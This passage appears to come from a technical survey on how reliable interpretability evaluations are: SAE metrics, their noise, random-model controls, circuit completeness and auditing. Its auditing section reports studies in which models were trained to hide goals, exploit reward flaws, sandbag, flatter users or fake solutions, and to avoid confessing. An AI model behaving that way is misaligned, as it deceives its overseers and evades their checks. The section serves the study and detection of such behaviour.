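Asiaee's bounds show how precisely an experiment has measured a score, but a precise score can still be uninformative. Before anyone treats a high score as evidence, the metric should give the same artifact about the same score each time and give a low score to an artifact that ought to fail.

Most of these tests concern SAEs, and one of the most common scores for SAEs is automatic interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it. A second model uses only the label to predict where the feature is active in other text. In the version called detection, it picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it estimates how strongly the feature is active, and the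 score is the correlation between these estimates and the real values.

### Features of untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing. The first had the weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and the third did this but kept the trained word embeddings. As a control that should fail completely, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token produced a different input each time it appeared.

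The noise control scored near chance on fuzzing. The random models often scored about as well as the trained one, and at 6.9 billion parameters their curves overlapped. The scores separated trained from random models better in the smallest Pythia models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

A random network can produce features that are easy to label because its input is already structured. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the values of the underlying features, most of them zero, and D holds their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that much of this structure also survives the nonlinear steps in a network.

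In an untrained model, the features that survive are mostly individual words. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or vehicle licences. A label that names the word will predict very well when such a feature is active, although the model has computed nothing of interest.

To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

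H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active on a single token has H = 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has H = log 8. H rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. The noise control also had high values, so a high H does not by itself indicate quality. But only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and well predicted by their labels.

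Heap and colleagues found that a high average score cannot show that an SAE's features came from training, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value and trains only the rest.
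- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at or above 0.8.
- The frozen encoder fixes the random vectors that determine when features are active, and trains the activation thresholds and the decoder.

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for automatic interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing on RAVEL's questions about cities. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the few features that best separate two classes of text. Their explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85.

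These baselines are partly trained, so they are less random than they sound. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The baseline with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder. Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 baseline because they suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn mostly by making small adjustments to their random starting directions, which would help explain why features change with the seed.

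A control in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows how much a trained encoder matters. Chanin made two damaged versions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The first had a shuffled decoder, so each feature added another feature's direction to the reconstruction. The second had random weights in both the encoder and decoder, with the threshold adjusted to keep about 125 features active per token, as in the original.

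| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Larger probing suite, 5 features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction but leaves the first three scores unchanged, because they depend only on when features are active. A frozen decoder can therefore lower those scores only by making the encoder learn something worse. The causal editing score does depend on the decoder, so it needs another explanation. The RAVEL test learns which features to swap. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, it may find a combination that edits effectively even if each direction means little on its own.

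All four metrics gave the fully random SAE a clearly lower score, so they pass the easiest version of the control. They are less reliable for SAEs that have learned only part of what they should. The fully random SAE still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so only a small part of the scale is useful. If that part runs from about 0.74 to 0.86, a gap of 0.03 is a quarter of it. "Nearly matched" may therefore understate the difference that Korznikov and colleagues found, although the two papers used different settings.

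Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth (TopK) recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the setup, as it did in the simulations that Choi and colleagues ran.

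### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises this kind of control. In the brain-scanning study behind the title, the error was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. A scan tests thousands of locations, and at the usual 5% level about one in twenty will look significant by chance. The same correction would remove the easiest false findings in a neural network. It would not help with a probe that does much better than chance on an untrained network, because that result is not due to chance.

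The paper's remedy is to compare a finding with what the same method returns on networks that cannot contain the mechanism. A researcher runs the full analysis on B randomised networks and counts the number b that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough to reach the 5% level.

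Each alternative to randomising every weight tests a different claim. Re-initialising a single block of layers shows whether the finding depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do by memorising. Testing a partly trained checkpoint shows whether the finding appeared early or late in training. Several of these need at most one extra run of the model, but a test like the one by Heap and colleagues takes a lot of compute because every randomised model needs its own SAE.

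*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing such a test a low bar. A trained network that beats all 20 random ones has learned something that affects the score, but the proposed explanation of what it learned can still be wrong. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

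### SAEBench

Controls can show that a metric gives scores that are too high, but not whether it can rank two reasonable SAEs. This matters because researchers improve SAEs through small changes and keep the variants that score best.

The standard tool for these comparisons is SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, released with more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Its eight original metrics include reconstruction, automatic interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL and feature absorption (a specific defect in how SAEs divide up concepts). Another metric measures how well an SAE can be used to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The remaining two were new:

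- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the N features that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.

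Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

SAEBench requires its metrics to be deterministic so that comparisons are fair. Fixing the seed achieves this, but it only hides the noise, because a different seed would have given a different score and possibly a different winner.

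### How large a difference has to be

Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, measured this noise by running each evaluation five times on one Gemma-2-2B SAE with different seeds. The SAE never changed, so any variation came from the metric. The audit covered six metrics, including a version of sparse probing that was added after publication and uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
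|---|---|---|---|
| Larger probing suite, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

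The last column is the gap that two SAEs need before a researcher who has run the metric once on each can be 95% confident that their true scores differ. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With a well-known s, the threshold would be 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 times s. But five runs give only a rough estimate of s, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

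smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one feature, s is 0.009, so two SAEs' scores have to differ by at least about 0.035 before we can tell which is better. Scores of 0.72 and 0.74 are too close. For TPP with 50 features removed, the required gap is almost as large as the score itself.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin says it falls to about 1.6s with three runs per SAE and about 1.0s with five, but the formula in the paper gives about 2.3s and 1.5s. By the formula's stricter figures, five runs would reduce the required gap for one-feature probing from 0.035 to about 0.013.

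RAVEL shows how an average can hide variation. Its overall score averages two parts: success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving other attributes alone. Across runs, these parts had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so runs that did better on one part must have tended to do worse on the other.

### Noise from training

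The 3.93s rule covers only the noise in the evaluation. Comparing training methods also requires accounting for random variation between training runs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, with three seeds each. For one-feature sparse probing, the version accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the training seed for 71%. The rest came from variation between checkpoints of the same run.

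The version explained more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Random numbers would almost never reach that level. Four of the seven were basic statistics such as reconstruction error. The other three were the larger probing suite's scores with one feature and with five features, and the overall RAVEL score. On nine of the 34 scores, the best version was different for each seed.

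The four versions may hardly differ in feature quality, in which case no metric should be able to rank them. But reconstruction error ranked them in the same order every time, so they differ consistently in at least one way. Researchers also use the benchmark to judge small changes like these.

### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin also trained four SAEs that differed much more and scored each one at 28 points during training. Most metrics improved steadily. TPP improved when it removed 10 or fewer features but declined in all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR declined in the two BatchTopK SAEs even at its usual setting of 10 features. Anyone who relied on these declining scores would conclude that training was making the SAEs worse.

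An SAE trained for longer isn't necessarily better in every respect, so a falling score suggests that a metric may be bad but doesn't prove it. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Chanin measured each SAE's quality by matching its learned features one-to-one with the true features and averaging the cosine similarities.

Sparse probing tracked this quality fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for the features and combinations that the SAEs could be expected to represent. TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of −0.03. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores with 500 removed. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

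In three variations of the artificial data, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin takes this as further evidence against the metric, but each variation had only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations from five points vary a lot by chance. The result with the perfect SAE is much stronger evidence against SCR.

SCR and TPP did give almost zero to the shuffled and random SAEs, so passing one control is not enough to validate a metric. Chanin recommends dropping both. Matryoshka SAEs would then lose two of the five metrics on which they did best.

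The larger probing suite was the most reliable metric outside reconstruction, which Chanin credits to its many datasets and the way it tunes each classifier. But it doesn't measure the decoder at all, and a random SAE scores about 0.75 on it. Sparse probing also stops being informative near the top of its range. In the artificial test with single features, 16-feature probes were more than 99% accurate on nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

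### Reliability of automatic labels

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined individual features and found automatic interpretability much less dependable than the audit's standard deviation of 0.004 suggests. The researchers scored roughly 160 to 270 features per experiment in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and repeated the labelling after changing one thing at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the label. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a purity score, which measures whether the feature's strongest activations fall on passages that express the label.

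Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance between repeated scores for the same feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. An ICC near zero means that two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. Estimates can be slightly negative. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

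| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to scores except in fuzzing, but sampling new passages almost completely changed which features scored well. So did switching to a new collection of text. Some of the change between collections may be legitimate, since a feature for legal language should rarely activate on computer code, but scores also differed between two collections of general web text.

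The ICC depends on how much scores differ between features, so it can be low even when each feature's score is fairly stable. On Pythia, average detection scores under different draws were between 0.61 and 0.63, with a spread across features of only about 0.06. When features score this similarly, a little noise is enough to reorder them.

The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Each average covers more than 200 features, so independent sampling errors should mostly have cancelled out. Something that affected all the features at once must have differed between the draws, perhaps the passages used for scoring. The spread between draws would then overstate the noise from ordinary sampling. Such a difference would not explain why the ranking of features also changed.

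van der Ben and colleagues also compared these sources of variation with the effect of using a different type of SAE. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the text for 38% and the SAE type for 2%. The largest share for SAE type anywhere was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the text accounted for 46%. These percentages leave out the stable differences between features, and the text collections included computer code, which made a large effect of text more likely.

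The comparison matters most when two papers use different pipelines. Within one paper, a researcher can score both SAEs on the same text with the same settings, and averaging over many features removes much of the noise. If each feature's score had an independent error of 0.1, the average over 1,000 features would have an error of 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003. This is close to the 0.004 that Chanin measured with 1,000 features, so the two results are compatible. Automatic scores can be good enough to compare two SAEs under identical conditions but still be a poor basis for picking the ten most interpretable features.

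### A check before using the scores

van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the evaluation with several random draws and requiring an ICC of at least 0.5. A second requirement concerns the k highest-scoring features. The researcher computes the Jaccard index between the top-k lists from two draws and divides it by the value expected by chance, which for N features is

k / (2N − k)

They call the ratio lift, and it should be at least 2.

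The second threshold is too lenient for short lists. With 250 features and k = 10, the chance value is 10/490, or 0.02. Two lists that share a single feature have an index of 1/19, or 0.053, and a lift of 2.6, so they pass even though nine of the ten features have changed. With k = 50, the same threshold is stricter, requiring about 18 or 19 shared features, but lists can still pass when most of their features have changed. Reporting the number of shared features beside the lift would show how much of the list has changed.

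A feature's score can vary widely even when its labels barely change, so checking only the labels would take less work but miss the problem. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical labels, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The ICC measures only repeatability. Every evaluation in the study used Gemini Flash as the judge, so a consistent bias in its judgements would not lower the ICC.

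## How much an artifact covers, including failure modes

An artifact can have an accurate, repeatable score and still describe only a small part of what a model does. Coverage is the share of some total that the artifact accounts for. For activations, the total is all the variation in a layer. For behaviours, it is every component that contributes to a task, or every prompt on which the model performs it. For failure modes, it is every way the model could go wrong, and nobody has a complete list of those. Good coverage of activations does not guarantee good coverage of behaviours or failure modes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reconstruct a layer almost perfectly even if nobody had noticed the feature that is active when the model deceives a user.

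### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance compares an SAE's errors with the total variation in the activations:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation on a token, ĥ the SAE's reconstruction of it, and h̄ the average activation.

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

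loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss when the layer's activations are set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the SAE recovers (3.2 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0) = 4.8/5.0, or 96%.

The remaining 0.2 can still matter. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so an increase of 0.2 on every token would lower that probability by about 18%. The same average increase could also come from a reconstruction that is perfect on 96% of tokens but raises the loss by 5 on the other 4%, making the correct answer about 150 times less likely there. Those might be the unusual tokens that a safety researcher cares about most.

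The 96% score also depends on how badly the model performs without the layer. If zeroing the layer raised the loss to 13.0 instead of 8.0, the same reconstruction would score 98%.

The two measures can rank SAEs differently. *ReSAE* (2026) trained SAEs on what remained of each layer's activations after removing a part that a linear formula could predict. These SAEs explained less of the original variance than ordinary ones, but the model's predictions worsened less when they replaced several layers at once.

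Neither measure shows whether the features are useful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, without explaining anything.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

A single high-variance direction can make explained variance misleadingly high. Suppose 99.9% of a layer's variance lies along one direction that carries nearly the same kind of signal in every text. An SAE that captured only this direction would explain 99.9% of the variance.

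*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The total score understates the error outside that direction by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. This factor was roughly 890 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Across the paper's models, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction ranged from 12% to 33%. The proposed fix reduced this error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the others.

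Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that papers use this name for several different quantities, so their percentages are not comparable. It also separates two possible causes of the error, structure that does not suit a sparse dictionary at all and imperfect training. One analysis fitted the error with a curve that levels off above zero, which would mean that larger SAEs never remove all of it, but the reason for the floor is unknown.

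*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split SAE error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. New SAEs trained on the remainder reconstructed it less accurately and learned less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. This suggests that the remainder contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary would find.

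### Feature absorption and hedging

A feature can also miss inputs that its label covers. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a feature for US cities that is inactive on "New York" and "Detroit".

Training encourages this because it rewards the SAE for using few features at a time. With clean features, the word "Detroit" would activate both "US city" and "Detroit". If the "Detroit" feature's direction also includes the "US city" direction, the SAE needs only the "Detroit" feature. The reconstruction is just as good, so explained variance and loss recovered cannot detect that the "US city" feature failed to activate.

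Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. A monitor could make up for random misses by checking several words, but a feature for words starting with D that misses "Detroit" because of absorption will tend to miss it every time.

Hedging is the opposite problem, in which an SAE has too few features and mixes related concepts. Suppose concept A appears alone on 30% of tokens and with concept B on another 10%, and the SAE has only one feature. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, a feature that points exactly along A has an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards B lowers the error to about 0.07, so training tilts the feature. Steering with this feature would then also add some of B.

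Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. Without hedging, the old features should not have moved towards the new ones any more than towards random directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 features, they always moved more towards the new ones, and the effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer.

Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs and hedging gets worse in narrower ones, so changing the dictionary size cannot solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries are more prone to hedging. With either problem, a feature that doesn't activate is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

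### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Circuits have a similar problem, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour while leaving out other components that the model also uses. Wang and colleagues proposed a test for this. If the circuit really contains everything relevant, then removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. For every subset K of the circuit C, this score should be small:

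incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

F is the average logit difference, and C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the full model without K. In the earlier example, suppose either of the two parallel sub-circuits alone gives a logit difference of 4, and C contains only the first. Removing the first sub-circuit leaves C with a logit difference of 0 and the model with 4, so the incompleteness is 4.

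The 26 heads in the indirect object circuit form about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and all the scores were small. They then built subsets one component at a time, each time adding the one that raised the score most. This produced scores of up to 3.09, which is large next to the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. Random subsets alone would not have revealed that the circuit fails this hardest version of the test.

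Measuring faithfulness would not have revealed that the circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit without the backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the main circuit, but even removing components at random showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the incompleteness to how researchers search for circuits. Most methods only break connections. As the earlier toy case showed, this can miss backups when either of two connections is enough (an OR gate), while restoring connections can miss those that only work together (an AND gate).

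They therefore combined the two searches and used a completeness test that needs less computation: remove the whole circuit from the model and measure the damage. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size. The two kinds were about equally faithful. The combined circuits also varied less between seeds, which supports the earlier explanation that redundancy causes some of the instability.

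An incomplete circuit can pass the removal test, because removing just one of an AND gate's connections is enough to break it. The damage could also come from removing general-purpose components. A circuit therefore needs to pass both the faithfulness test and the removal test. Even then, the result applies only to the prompts used, since circuits can differ between prompt templates.

### How often attribution graphs give a satisfactory account

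In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each graph traces how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is the most informative figure for coverage across prompts.

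The one-quarter figure is a rough, subjective estimate, and the prompts were not a random sample of what users ask. Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the figure is not the share of the model that the graphs explain.

The graphs describe a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the MLP neurons. Error nodes account for the difference between the replacement and the original on each prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the features fail to capture. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

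It can be hard to tell whether a gap is in the tool or in the model. Researchers found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss the computation that matters, so a safety audit that uses it and finds no problem should change a person's view only modestly. We can learn little from a clean result unless we know how often the audit would detect a fault that is present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain fault. If the audit would find the fault 25% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 7.7%. If it would find the fault 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%.

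### Measuring detection with planted faults

Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting faults themselves. One team trains hidden behaviours into models, and auditors who don't know what the behaviours are try to find them. Only some auditors get interpretability tools, and the difference in success rates between the two groups measures how much the tools help.

In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the goal. Four teams are too few to measure what any particular tool contributed, and people who know the answer cannot play again.

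AI auditors can repeat the game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools found the same hidden goal in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. Anthropic reports that interpretability and data search were key to winning. However, it had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent's success rates may be lower on other models. A separate agent that only chatted with models found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With so few behaviours, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

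Detection rates should also be reported with false alarms, since an auditor who flags every model will catch every fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless models with models that hid their abilities during tests. At first, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. Once they could train the models, they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues say their experiment is too small to estimate detection rates.

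### AuditBench

AuditBench is the largest test of this kind described here. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They taught each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess in one of two ways. One had the model imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

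The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The test included no harmless models and did not penalize wrong guesses, so the success rates give little information about false alarms.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied openings for texts, which the audited model continued outside its usual chat format, and it did not examine the model's internals.

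Results were much worse for white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations. The table shows how the average success rate with five such tools differed from the rate with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was taught | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | less than 1 point |
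| Documents | With penalty | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | With penalty | −3.8 points |

These changes almost cancel out across all 56 models, but the effects of individual tools differ greatly. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered model often admitted to faults it did not have. SAEs made little difference overall, while a tool that describes activations in ordinary language did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

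SAEs did help in one case. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat, but in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features led it to ask about AI policy. With this many models and tools, a few gaps that large would appear by chance, but chance is less likely here because the features were linked to the questions the agent asked. With two black-box tools, it found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

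Although they seem to conflict, these results and Anthropic's finding that interpretability was key to winning the earlier game could both be right, because the benefit may depend on how the researchers planted the fault. AuditBench modelled its document-based training on that game, and this is the only kind of training for which white-box tools clearly helped.

An agent can fail even when its tool finds something relevant. On the model that faked coding solutions, the SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. AuditBench therefore measures the tool and the agent together, and a more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

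### What a perfect score would show

Even an auditor who finds every planted fault may miss many others. Suppose an auditor finds 30 out of 30. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is

(1 − m)³⁰

This equals 5% when m is about 0.095, so at 95% confidence the auditor could still miss almost one fault in ten. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would have to find 299 out of 299 faults.

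The calculation assumes that the 30 faults are independent and drawn at random from the kind of fault we care about. Models that share a behaviour don't provide independent evidence about new behaviours. If an auditor found the planted behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, the sample would contain only 14 different behaviours, and the corresponding limit on the miss rate for new behaviours would be about 19%. Running the auditor 16 times on each model gives a better estimate for that model but adds no new faults.

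### Planted and natural faults

A larger sample would not help if planted faults are unlike natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training, like that used to plant faults, changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. Faults that develop gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find.

Tests that use deliberately trained faults could also underestimate how well an audit detects accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberately trained faults may be harder to detect, because a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to write out reasoning about underperforming that an auditor could read.

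AuditBench planted the same 14 behaviours using different combinations of training methods. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which combination, if any, resembles the faults of a future model, so a detection rate should always come with a description of how the faults were planted.

Audits of real models find faults that nobody planted, but they cannot show what share of those faults they found. Anthropic's agents found several unexpected behaviours in Claude 4 models before release, but there was no list of the ones they missed. Tests with planted faults are also affected by the lack of a complete list. Llama 3.3 70B already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it, so an agent that correctly reported one of those could be marked wrong.

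Auditors could estimate how many faults they have missed with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one auditor finds 20 faults, a second finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two have found 25 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. This only works if the auditors search independently and every fault is equally easy to find. Two auditors with the same tools tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low, and the estimate leaves out any fault their tools can't detect.

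## Whether findings survive a retrained or updated model

A test with planted faults covers only one version of a model. Developers then fine-tune the model, compress it to make it cheaper to run, and eventually replace it with one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning or compression usually leaves the layers and activations in the same format, so a researcher can apply an old probe or SAE to the new version and see how well it works. A model trained from scratch has no such correspondence with the old one, so the researcher first has to decide what would count as finding the same thing again.

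### What counts as the same mechanism

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7, along with all their weights, would leave a model's outputs unchanged. If head 3 in layer 5 of one model copies names, looking at head 3 in layer 5 of another model would therefore tell us very little. Two models could work identically and still have lists of name-copying heads with a Jaccard index of zero.

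Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of different models can correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, such as after two billion tokens.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way.
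- Configurational: they occupy a similar region or form a similar shape in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers only the functional kind strictly necessary, but the others can strengthen the case that two mechanisms are the same. Induction heads are similar across models in most of these ways. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar times and sit at similar relative depths. They also work with an earlier head in each model, although that link is part of the definition of an induction circuit.

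### Previous-token heads across seeds and sizes

To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The score for a head is its average attention to the previous token in a sentence of n tokens:

R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when processing token i, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that gave the previous token 90%, 60% and 90% of its attention in a four-token sentence would score 0.8.

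The experiment covered nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. In almost every run, the highest score of any head rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance across all the models. In larger models, the score rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher level.

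The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the 14-million-parameter model, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Their positions varied even more between model sizes, although later layers generally gave less attention to the previous token.

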